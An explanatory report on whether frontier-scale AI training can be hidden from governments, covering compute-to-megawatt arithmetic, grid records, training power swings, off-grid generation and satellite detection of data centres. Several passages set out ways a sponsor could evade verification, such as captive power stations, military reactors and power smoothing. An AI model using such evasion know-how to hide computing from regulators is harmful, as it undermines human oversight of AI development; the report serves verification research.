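# Whether frontier-scale AI training can be concealed from governments

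## What would have to be hidden, and from whom

Frontier-scale training uses about as much computing as the largest AI training efforts of the time, an amount that rises every year. It occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for months, in buildings that can draw as much electricity as a city. Governments care where it happens because computing is one of the few inputs to advanced AI that an outsider can measure. Several proposals for international agreements would forbid training above a fixed amount of computing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that four name an amount, with the strictest limit a thousandth of the loosest.

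A rule of that kind and a domestic law that makes companies report their largest projects both work only if somebody would notice a developer who ignored them. The worry in both cases is a covert project, meaning AI development that its sponsor conceals from a government or treaty partner.

### Training runs and their units

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers. Training sets those numbers. Chips pass text or other data through the model, measure how far the output is from the target, adjust the numbers slightly, and repeat. A training run is this process from start to finish, and it produces a file that the developer can copy and use. Using the finished model, called inference, also takes chips, often the same ones.

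Analysts measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that it performs. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centres, counts only a model's final run as "training compute" and leaves out the earlier experiments, which can account for much more of the computing. Epoch AI estimates that one of the biggest known runs cost $490 million, while OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development in 2025 was about $9 billion. The two figures are for different companies, so the comparison is loose, but a covert project would probably have to hide experiments as well as the final run, unless it could use results that others had obtained openly.

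Chips differ in speed, so computing capacity is commonly expressed in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 data-centre chips that would match it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database sets one H100e at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, the H100's peak speed with low-precision 8-bit numbers.

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment draws, and facility power is what the whole site draws, including cooling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the usual ratio of facility power to IT power at about 1.3. Epoch AI now assumes a peak ratio of 1.2 for very large companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence about a site. Published figures for both kinds of power are usually capacities. Epoch AI estimates that actual draw during training averages about three-quarters of the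 peak.

### Four secrets

People who ask whether training can stay hidden may have any of four facts in mind.

One thing that would have to be hidden is a facility's existence. An undeclared site is a computing facility whose existence or purpose its operator has not disclosed to the government or treaty body entitled to know. Absence from a public map does not make a site undeclared. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that its database covered 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 78. It concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later and that will reach roughly 100 MW of IT power, with a lower threshold outside the United States, so an older or smaller data centre can be missing from the database even if the local utility and tax office know about it.

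Knowing who owns a facility does not establish who uses it. Epoch AI's data list SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as the owner of the Colossus 1 site in Memphis and its competitor Anthropic as the user. The same data show a DayOne site at Nusajaya with about 280,000 H100e in January 2026 but list no user for it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that some leading developers mainly rent their computing, and the arrangement for a particular building is often a commercial secret, which need not break any rules.

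An operator could also hide what its chips compute. Even a publicly known site with a publicly known tenant can house a secret training run, which is called hidden use. Large data centres run many jobs in parallel, and observers can get a fair idea of a building's computing capacity from the cooling plant outside but can learn little about which jobs it runs. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, therefore treat unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs as separate violations. Researchers disagree about how hard hidden use is to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors with continuous access to the chips to succeed, partly because their assessment allows for switching the hardware off as a last resort. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge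 the task difficult if the chips are to keep doing permitted work. An operator can disguise one job as another, and rival states would need computers they both trust to re-run the work and check it.

The last secret is how capable the resulting model is. An observer who knows the building, the tenant and the length of the training run might still have little idea, because training compute is an imperfect guide to capability. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5 took less training compute than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch AI has also estimated a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores, but outsiders cannot test a model that never leaves the laboratory. Scher and Thiergart note that even when the developer cooperates, an evaluator must establish that the model being tested is the one the developer trained or deployed.

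### The observers

Observers look for signatures, the traces an activity leaves, such as heat, power draw, purchases or hiring. The signatures an observer can access depend on its legal position.

- A domestic regulator can have the power to demand records and enter buildings, but it has to know whom to ask.
- A foreign intelligence service has no right of entry. It relies on informants and on national technical means: a state's own satellites, sensors and signals interception, used without the other side's cooperation. Wasil and colleagues stretch the term to include whistleblowers, customs data and financial intelligence.
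- A treaty inspectorate goes where the host state has agreed to let it go, which might include data centres, chip factories and the offices of developers.
- The public and the legislature have journalists, researchers, neighbours and, in the legislature's case, hearings. Epoch AI is itself an observer of this kind, working from commercial satellite images, building permits and company statements.

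A company hiding training from its own government has to evade people with legal authority over it. A state-run project is sponsored by its own government, so it hides from other countries and perhaps from its own legislature. Scher and Thiergart write mainly about state-run projects and assume the state is sophisticated and has ample resources. Methods that would catch such a state should generally catch a company too, but methods that work against companies may not work against states.

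### From FLOP to chips and megawatts

The physical size of a run follows from its FLOP by one formula:

chips = total FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds)

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other.

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which SpaceXAI (then called xAI) released in 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If H100s with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second run at 40 per cent utilisation for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, each performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations, so the job would take about 145,000 chips. At 1.3 kW per chip, including its share of the servers and networking, the IT equipment would draw about 190 MW. The whole facility would draw about 1.3 times as much, or 245 MW. That is enough for about a quarter of a million American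 homes, by Epoch AI's rule of thumb that a gigawatt serves about a million.

Epoch AI has also estimated the resources behind Grok 4 another way, using public statements about chips and their use to reach a figure of 246 million H100-hours. Spread over the same 100 days, that would require a somewhat smaller installation.

| | Worked example | Epoch AI on Grok 4, spread over 100 days |
|---|---|---|
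| H100 chips | 145,000 | about 102,000 |
| IT power per chip | 1.3 kW | 1.4 kW |
| IT power | 190 MW | about 145 MW |
| Ratio of facility to IT power | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Facility power | 245 MW | about 175 MW |

The gap comes mostly from the speed per chip. The example assumes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second from each H100, while Epoch AI's two figures for Grok 4 imply about 5.6 × 10¹⁴. Epoch AI warns that its inputs were uncertain and xAI's statements vague, so agreement within a factor of 1.5 is about as good as one could expect.

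Number format matters more. The example's peak of 10¹⁵ is roughly the H100's rate with 16-bit numbers, about half the 8-bit rate that defines an H100e. Epoch AI believes that most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, the same run would need about 73,000 chips and 95 MW of IT power if utilisation stayed at 40 per cent, which is not guaranteed. Observers who estimate megawatts from FLOP should allow for an uncertainty of at least a factor of two.

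A developer could also use fewer chips by training for longer. Doubling the training time halves the number of chips needed, so the example's run could be done in a full year with about 40,000 H100s and 52 MW of IT power.

### Today's largest runs and sites

The largest data centres are now far larger than that example. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle, an Amazon campus in Indiana that serves Anthropic, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Tennessee, follows with about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, has about 824 MW. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. About 80 per cent of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the top two could easily be in the reverse order.

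Colossus 2 ranks first by computing power, rather than by electricity, in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* because its chips do more computing per megawatt. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the site would have about 1.1 million H100e from July; the record in September 2024 was 100,000. At that size, and on the example's assumptions, all of Colossus 2 could repeat the Grok 4 run in about two weeks, or an eighth of it could do so in a little over 100 days while the rest served customers.

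Since 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten, so the leading sites gain roughly 40 per cent more computing per megawatt each year. A training run of fixed size therefore has a smaller electrical signature each year, even as the largest runs grow.

The current size of those runs is uncertain. In September 2026, Epoch AI listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, more than a year after its release. No developer of a closed frontier model from 2026 appears to have published a compute figure. Informal guesses for some of these models are around 10²⁷ FLOP, but they are based on assumptions about chips and run length, not on disclosures. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question about whether anyone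 will reach 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027, acknowledges that the exact amount is often proprietary. Ordinary business confidentiality therefore already hides the size of the largest runs from the public, even though anyone can look up the companies' buildings.

### Size and duration

Whether a prohibited training run would be too large to hide depends on the rule's compute limit. The strictest limit in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison is 10²⁴ FLOP. By the formula, a run of that size would need about 290 H100s for 100 days, drawing less than half a megawatt. Every method of observation has a detection floor, a facility size below which it can't distinguish a computing site from ordinary buildings or electrical loads. Koopmanschap and Barten think sites remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100e, or 10 MW, if nobody is trying to conceal them. Under the example's assumptions, a site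 with 10,000 H100s would need almost four years for a run the size of Grok 4.

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate, so a four-year run that began at the frontier would be far behind it at the end. A sponsor who wanted to finish sooner would need a large site. Among the large sites Epoch AI tracked in 2025, reaching a gigawatt of facility power took between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction. Unless the sponsor used an existing site, it would have to hide the construction as well as the training. Late discovery may be of little use to the observer. Wasil and colleagues ask that verification give warning before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage, which could mean before the run is over. Whether frontier-scale training can be concealed therefore depends on whom it must be hidden from, how large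 it is, and how long it must stay hidden.

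## Electricity supply and load patterns

The 245 MW facility in the worked example would need either a high-voltage grid connection or its own power station. A grid connection involves paperwork with the utility and visible outdoor equipment, and most of this is in place before the chips start running.

### From the grid to the chips

The first evidence is the developer's connection request, which must tell the utility where the site is, how many megawatts it needs and when, so that the utility can work out whether its network can carry the load. The applicant may be an unknown subsidiary that describes the project vaguely, but if it understates the megawatts, it will not get enough power. If the network is too weak, the utility builds a transmission line to a new substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Inside the site, power usually passes through an uninterruptible power supply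 (UPS), which uses batteries and electronics to keep the computers running until the backup generators start.

| Step | Record | Who can consult it | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection request | Location, megawatts, start date, applicant | Utility; regulator on demand | Usually nothing |
| Transmission line | Route permits, land agreements | Utility, planning authority, landowners | Towers and a cleared strip of land |
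| Substation | Engineering drawings, network models | Utility, grid operator | A fenced yard of electrical equipment |
| Transformers | Orders, ratings, delivery dates | Manufacturer, buyer | Number and approximate size of the units |
| Backup generation | Air-quality permits, fuel purchases | Environmental regulator; often the public in the United States | Rows of generators and fuel tanks |
| Meter | Energy used, usually in intervals of minutes | Utility, customer; regulator on demand | Nothing |

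An outsider can count the transformers and generators in satellite images of a data center and estimate its maximum power draw. Actual use may be much lower, since utilities install spare transformers and developers often build the grid connection well before they fill the halls with equipment. In the United States, some information from utilities becomes public when a state commission sets terms for large customers. For instance, staff testimony to the Missouri Public Service Commission discusses making these customers pay for the power-quality problems they cause. Such cases cover large customers as a class and need not reveal how much power any one of them uses.

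Wasil and colleagues suggest that a foreign intelligence service could obtain grid data by espionage or measure grid activity with its own devices. As a precedent, they cite economists who compared China's electricity consumption with its reported growth and suspected that the growth figures were too high. National consumption figures would be far too coarse to reveal a single site, because a site drawing 245 MW all year would use 2.1 TWh of the roughly 10,000 TWh that China uses. The foreign service would need figures for a district or a substation.

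Backup power can also reveal a data centre to the utility. When a fault on the network makes the voltage dip, a data centre may switch to its own supply, which removes its load from the grid within seconds. In northern Virginia in July 2024, a routine fault caused about 1,500 MW of data-centre load to disconnect across 25 to 30 substations. At a webinar, CIGRE (2025), an association of power-grid engineers, listed other events, including some in Ireland, the largest involving 321 MW, and two faults that tripped American sites of 68 and 80 MW. A utility engineer could search the records of such an event for a customer that behaved like a data centre but had described itself as something else. Cryptocurrency mines in Texas have tripped in the same way, so this test would produce false positives.

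### A high, flat load

A utility trying to find data centres among its customers would look for a high load that barely changes between day and night. Most commercial buildings use much more power during working hours. A training run continues through nights and weekends, partly because the chips cost too much to leave idle. Power demand from inference depends more on when users are awake, although the US Department of Energy describes the demand of regular data centres as relatively constant.

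A regulator could also use the meter to make a rough estimate of how much computing a site has done. The H100s in the worked example perform about 2.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule of facility energy, and the 100-day run would use about 590 GWh. From that reading, the regulator could calculate a total of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which might be off by a factor of two or more, but could not tell which jobs the chips had run.

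Many other customers have flat loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which probably misses many company-owned and Chinese sites. They also cite 137 cryptocurrency mines identified by the US Energy Information Administration, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW and up to 500 MW at a single site. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock.

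The cryptocurrency mines are the hardest comparison because they are also buildings full of chips. Their average capacity is 75 MW. A year-long version of the worked example would draw about 68 MW of facility power, so the average mine on that list could power it. If a mine's owner replaced the machines with AI chips, the utility's consumption records might hardly change.

Several hundred to a thousand candidates is a manageable list. An investigator can quickly rule out many of them, such as smelters, which take in ore and send out metal. The list grows fast at smaller sizes. At 1 MW, Koopmanschap and Barten can only estimate that there are between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, and hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and cold stores have similar loads. At 100 kW, a computing site's load resembles that of millions of American businesses. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s draw about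 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and consider that too small for power use to be a helpful clue. A search by load size and flatness therefore works only above roughly 10 MW, and investigators still have to check the candidates it finds by other means.

### Power swings during training

A large training run's power draw rises and falls with each short step of training, an unusual pattern that billing data don't show because they are averaged over many minutes. In each step, every chip processes its share of the data at close to full power. The chips then exchange results so that they all hold the same updated model, and their power draw falls towards idle during the exchange. No chip can begin the next step until the exchange is complete, so the power draw of tens of thousands of chips changes in unison.

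*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports the power drawn by racks of H100 chips during a large production job. Most of the variation lay between 0.2 and 3 Hz (cycles per second). The gap between drops in power ranges from about a second to tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job, and the chips also pause when the system saves a copy of the model. The paper puts the swings at tens of megawatts within a single data centre in extreme cases, and at up to hundreds of megawatts for the largest jobs.

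A simple calculation gives power swings of a similar size. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) assumes that an H100 draws 700 W when working and about 100 W when idle. After accounting for losses in the power supply, the difference at the grid is 667 W per chip, or 66.7 MW for 100,000 chips. For the 145,000 chips in the worked example, the swing would be at most 97 MW, which assumes that every chip drops fully to idle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models a drop of about 30 per cent, based on published measurements, which would give a swing of about 34 MW for the same 145,000 chips.

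The swing is this large only if all the chips are working on one job. When a site runs many independent jobs, some draw more power while others draw less. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize* (2026) explains that grid studies usually assume the combined fluctuation of independent jobs grows only with the square root of their number. On that assumption, a hundred equal jobs together swing ten times as much as one. The paper examines whether a shared limit on power could synchronize separate jobs. If it could, a large swing would be weaker evidence of a single large job.

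One of the most detailed public accounts from the grid's side comes from Dominion Energy, a utility in Virginia. In July 2025, after a transmission line went out of service, the power on another line swung by 10 to 15 MW, which looked like a sign of an unstable network. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) traced the swings to one of two feeds into a data centre rated at 100 MW. The load had already been cycling at 0.4 Hz before the outage, which only shifted its power onto a single line. About a year of data showed that the frequency had changed several times. It was 0.7 Hz in the summer of 2024, most often 0.2 Hz after that, and 0.4 Hz only after nearly a year of operation.

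Dominion could trace the load from its own records because instruments at the substations reported 60 times a second. Those measurements could not show what the computers were doing, and Mishra and colleagues do not claim that the computers were training a model. The signal also weakened quickly with distance. Upstream, the swing divided among several lines and transformers, and the four generating units at the nearest power plant had no relevant response.

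That result suggests that an observer would struggle to detect training without the utility's help. Anyone can record voltage and frequency from a wall socket, but if a swing of 10 to 15 MW is negligible at the nearest power plant, it is unlikely to stand out in another city. Much larger disturbances are easier to detect. Choukse and colleagues describe a faulty generating unit in Florida that set off an oscillation in January 2019, with a driving force of roughly 200 MW, which stopped only when the unit was disconnected from the grid. A foreign intelligence service might be able to detect the very largest training jobs remotely, but no one appears to have demonstrated this publicly.

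Even a utility can overlook a load pattern that spans several sites. According to *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), each alarm in a grid control room monitors one quantity at one location. When neighbouring facilities share a training job, their loads rise and fall together, but an operator sees only separate alarms. The paper proposes an index of the share of load variation across N substations that follows a single common pattern. The index should be about 1/N if the sites' loads vary independently and closer to 1 if they vary together.

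Electric arc furnaces also cause fast swings in load. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a May 2026 alert from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, names AI training and arc furnaces as the loads most likely to set off oscillations. A furnace melts steel in batches, so its consumption should vary much more over the day than a training site's. A load that is flat from hour to hour and cycles every second or so is therefore stronger evidence of training than either feature alone. A data centre's power equipment can still produce misleading oscillations. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted* (2026) describes a two-hour oscillation at about 14.7 Hz in an area of Virginia with many data centres, which was caused by one facility's uninterruptible power supply equipment and was unrelated to its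 computing.

### What smoothing does to the signal

Utilities want to eliminate these swings. Power stations may take from one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand, according to NVIDIA, and a repeating swing at the wrong frequency can damage turbines. E&E News reported that a NERC white paper calls the swings a "high likelihood, high impact" risk. Southern Company, a utility group in the south-eastern United States, already limits the variation in a facility's power to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz and to 2.5 MW between 5 and 55 Hz.

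Choukse and colleagues compare three ways to meet such limits. Software can give the chips filler calculations whenever their activity drops. This kept power as high as the chips' rated maximum and slowed training by less than 5 per cent. Nvidia's GB200 chips have a built-in minimum power setting. In a simulation based on the recorded H100 job, setting the minimum at 90 per cent of rated power increased energy use by 10.5 per cent. Batteries or capacitors in the racks can charge during the pauses and discharge during the computing. This avoids wasting power but requires extra equipment.

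Filler work and power floors reduce the fast swings in a site's power draw, but they also raise the average load and make it even flatter, so the site is at least as conspicuous in ordinary consumption records. Energy storage in the racks can remove the swings without adding much to the total load.

Some of the signal will often remain. The GB200's floor still allows power to vary by at least 20 per cent of the chip's rating, so the floor alone cannot hold a 100 MW job to a range of 10 MW. In the calculation that gave a 66.7 MW swing for 100,000 H100s, the largest single-frequency component is about 25 MW. Southern Company's limit would require cutting that component by some 60 per cent, and the remainder could be as large as the swing that Dominion traced. To check its limit at 55 Hz, Southern Company needs more than 110 readings a second, far more than the two a second that were enough,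 in simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, to recognise an undisguised training run inside a known data centre. The new limits may therefore weaken the signal while leading utilities to install better instruments for measuring it.

Smoothing the power draw of training sites is becoming ordinary practice. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes smoothing software for a large GB200 installation that users can turn on with a single setting. An investigator therefore can't treat smoothing as evidence of bad faith, or a smooth load as evidence that no training is taking place. *Large Data Center Load Study Considerations* (2025), from ESIG, a group of power-system engineers, gives variable power as the key feature of training sites and lists the same grid-facing hardware for training and inference. Grid records would therefore contain little to distinguish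 the two once the variation is smoothed out.

### Generation off the grid

An operator that generates all its own power files no connection request and has no utility meter, and the utility's instruments can't detect swings in its load. Koopmanschap and Barten consider off-grid generation a relatively straightforward way to avoid power monitoring at any scale, and say that policies encouraging data centres to bring their own generation could make it normal. Off-grid generation does avoid utility records, but generating hundreds of megawatts leaves other traces.

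At 40 per cent efficiency, gas turbines supplying a 245 MW site burn about 1.4 million cubic metres of gas a day, which in practice requires a pipeline. The gas supplier then holds the connection request and meter readings that the electric utility would otherwise have had. The turbines also give off about 370 MW of heat, on top of the heat from the chips, and make enough noise for neighbours to complain. In the United States, large turbines generally need an air permit, which describes the equipment and its expected emissions. SpaceXAI supplies Colossus 2, in Tennessee, partly from gas turbines just across the border in Mississippi, so a search of Tennessee's permits alone would miss them. A state that wanted secrecy could waive the permit, but the turbines would still need a gas supply.

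A captive power station, which serves a single customer, could also supply a data centre. Wasil and colleagues mention placing a data centre inside a power plant as a way to evade energy monitoring. If the plant used to supply the grid, the grid operator will record a fall in its output. An inspector with access to the plant's books can compare the fuel it burns with the electricity it sends out, and a persistent gap means that something on the site is using the difference. At a hydroelectric plant, the inspector would use water flow instead of fuel. An outsider without either set of figures would see only the coal trains, chimneys and transmission lines normal for a power station.

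Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility of powering covert training with military reactors. They count at least 100 American naval reactors, with electrical outputs from tens to the low hundreds of megawatts, and judge that a state could covertly set up hundreds of megawatts for training, though not easily. A naval reactor needs no gas contract and can run for years without refuelling, and military secrecy would cover most of its paperwork. It would still release about two units of heat for every unit of electricity, and it would need a specialised crew and guards. Most naval reactors are already in use in submarines and aircraft carriers, so a state would have to take vessels out of service or build more reactors, and rival intelligence services watch fleets and shipyards closely. Few states build such reactors, and a company hiding from its own government could hardly obtain one.

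## Buildings, cooling and heat seen from above

An operator that burns its own gas or draws on a captive power station can stay out of the utility's records, but it still has to get rid of heat. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat in its chips, power supplies, fans and pumps, and only a trace leaves the building as light in optical fibres. The 245 MW facility in the worked example would therefore give off about 245 MW of heat day and night, as much as 160,000 domestic fan heaters.

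### Cooling equipment as a clue

Most sites pass this heat to the outside air with equipment on the roof or beside the halls. An air-cooled chiller is a long box that cools the liquid circulating through the building and blows the heat upwards through a grid of small fans. A cooling tower evaporates water to remove heat, and its fans can be several metres wide. Both normally stand in the open because they need a free flow of air. A site needs more of them as its computers draw more power.

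The buildings are a poorer guide than the cooling equipment. Large pale halls with flat roofs look much like warehouses, and Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio keeps some of its computers in weatherproof tents. Backup generators can also mislead, because their total capacity is sometimes far below the site's peak power, and this is increasingly true of the largest sites. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, says his team often has little information about a site's power other than its cooling. The team estimates power from the cooling, then can use that figure to estimate computing capacity and cost.

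### Epoch AI's method

Epoch AI learns of most data centre sites from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media. If a report names only a town or county, the staff search that area in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land there and found buildings that matched a known Amazon site in Indiana. They also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for part of Prometheus.

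The staff distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory by looking for a combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. The substation can be hard to recognise in China, where it is often inside a building with only the cables showing. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, with pixels 10 metres across, are detailed enough to show roughly when land was cleared and a roof was built. Counting the cooling fans requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less.

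The next step is to identify the type of cooling and measure it. Epoch AI fitted statistical models to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, so it can predict how much heat a unit removes from the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it covers. Two formulas convert the result into power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak ratio of facility power to IT power

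The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the same equipment removes. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, at one building on Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, and its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW of cooling.

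The last step goes from power to chips:

chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads cover the ordinary processors, memory and networking around the AI chips. For most chips other than Nvidia's, Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74, so a chip rated at 500 W accounts for 870 W of IT power. Satellite images don't show the chips, so Epoch AI infers their type from who owns the site and what that company was buying about three months earlier, unless the company has disclosed it. An observer of an undeclared site might not know the owner and would then have to guess the chip type.

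An observer who got a site's megawatts right could still misjudge its computing by a factor of two or more by assuming the wrong generation of chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives the campus about 199,000 H100e on 237 MW of IT power in September 2026 and projects 904,000 H100e on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. Computing per megawatt would rise 2.7 times in two years.

The estimates of power are better. Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it, but Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. In other cases, they were between 77 and 118 per cent of a reference value, such as an estimate based on a known number of chips. Epoch AI tuned the model partly on those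 reference values, so it may be less accurate for new sites. Epoch AI's wider margin of error, a factor of 1.4 for most sites, is therefore safer to use.

The larger mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, although it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power per rack. For now, a large AI site can lack the most useful clue even when nobody is trying to hide the site.

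In November 2025, Epoch AI tracked 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100e, roughly 15 per cent of the AI computing delivered worldwide. By August 2026, its list had 75 sites across North America, Europe and Asia, and the share covered has since reached about 45 per cent. This growth shows how much a small team can find with public sources. It is little evidence about concealment, because nearly all these sites belong to companies that announced them, applied for permits or at least did not try to keep them secret.

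### Ajman and Colossus

Two case studies in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* show what an analyst can learn once the location is known. Its author had also worked on Epoch AI's database.

The first is a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna, the developer, announced the project in October 2024 and said it had broken ground, which an image from the day before confirmed. In April 2025, the company said the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed that the builders had not finished the foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion around August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company first planned to begin operation by the third quarter of 2025, which was too optimistic, and later gave December 2026 as the date for the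 initial phase.

The archive also held an image from May 2024, five months before the announcement, that showed two fenced construction yards on the site. Anyone could have viewed it at the time, but nothing in it pointed to a data centre. The analyst could interpret the yards because Khazna had since disclosed what it was building there. The builders of a covert data centre would not disclose this, so an observer might not be able to identify the site until the cooling equipment arrived, late in construction.

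At Colossus 1 in Memphis, the local utility had published the capacities of two substations, 8 MW and 150 MW. Later images showed a third, about as large as the 150 MW one, and the analyst inferred that it would also supply about 150 MW, which matched the utility's own statements. Estimates based on cooling equipment were less precise here, ranging from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

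Overhead pictures also exposed a breach of the rules at Colossus. The company was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines in 2024, but photographs showed 35 by April 2025. The photographs came from an aeroplane flight arranged to take them, so somebody already had reason to look. After public complaints the company began removing turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12, within the 15 it was by then allowed.

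The Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary satellite images are good for following construction but poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because the buildings can be too generic to pick out. Epoch AI's search in Mississippi suggests that images can still locate an unknown site if another source narrows the search to a county. The Federation also notes that Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers on computing and AI policy, argued in 2024 that satellites reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. Epoch AI's work has weakened that objection for power capacity, but it still holds for the number and type of chips.

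### Thermal images

A photograph in visible light can show a finished chiller, but usually not whether it is running. An infrared camera records the heat that surfaces give off, so it can help distinguish a working data centre from an empty one. Scher and Thiergart add that a data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips and cooling run constantly, whereas most buildings warm and cool with the sun and their occupants.

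Resolution has been the main obstacle. Each pixel from the thermal camera on Landsat 8, an American public satellite, covers a square 100 metres across. A computing hall of 2,000 square metres would fill a fifth of one pixel and blend with its car park and neighbours. At a resolution of 3.5 metres, the same hall covers about 160 pixels, and an analyst can distinguish the roof, the rows of chillers and the substation.

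SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images from space, released a picture at this resolution of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The company says the picture shows the cooling systems, the substations and the equipment under heavy load. But heat alone does not distinguish a bitcoin mine from an AI data centre.

SatVu's larger claims are sales material and need independent tests. *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* tells investors that they can detect the day a data centre goes live, and offers round-the-clock monitoring "regardless of weather". Thermal cameras work at night, but cloud blocks infrared light as well as visible light. According to DataCentreNews UK, SatVu says a future group of satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day. The Federation of American Scientists thinks useful heat signatures are likely to be visible at 3.5-metre resolution and recommends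 research on them, but its case studies did not test thermal images.

### How small a site can be recognised

The best-known public test of automatic recognition used an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed four smaller ones, of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

The sample contained only four sites below 10 MW, and these were the four that the classifier missed. A classifier that could recognise half of such sites would miss all four about once in 16 tries, so the test does not prove that small sites are undetectable. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true detection floor could lie anywhere in that range.

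Koopmanschap and Barten give the success rate for the larger sites but not the number of sites tested. That number matters because a classifier that misses none of n sites could still, at 95 per cent confidence, have a true miss rate of up to about 3/n, which is 10 per cent for 30 sites and 1 per cent for 300. They also do not give the false-alarm rate, which is needed to judge how the classifier would perform on a whole country. They warn that their 10 MW figure rests on this one analysis.

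The type of cooling equipment changes with the size of the site, which is a physical reason to expect a lower limit somewhere near there.

| Computing | Heat | Usual equipment outside | Where else it appears in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Arrays of cooling towers | 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 m², 3 per cent of smaller ones |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers: 3 per cent of commercial buildings, 19 per cent of floor space |
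| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | Packaged air conditioning: 43 per cent of commercial buildings |

Rarity alone does not separate a 10 MW site from a 1 MW site, since both figures are 3 per cent. A 10 MW site looks odd because it has so much cooling equipment for the size of its building. Ten thousand H100s fit into about 2,000 square metres, the floor area of a supermarket, while cooling towers usually serve buildings at least nine times as large. Some big AI sites, including Stargate at Abilene, use air-cooled chillers instead. One such chiller can remove roughly a megawatt of heat, so a 10 MW site would need about ten, plus spares, around a small building. A 1 MW site needs one or two, as a hospital or a hotel might. At 100 kW, the installation fits inside a 12-metre container with condensers like those behind a shop.

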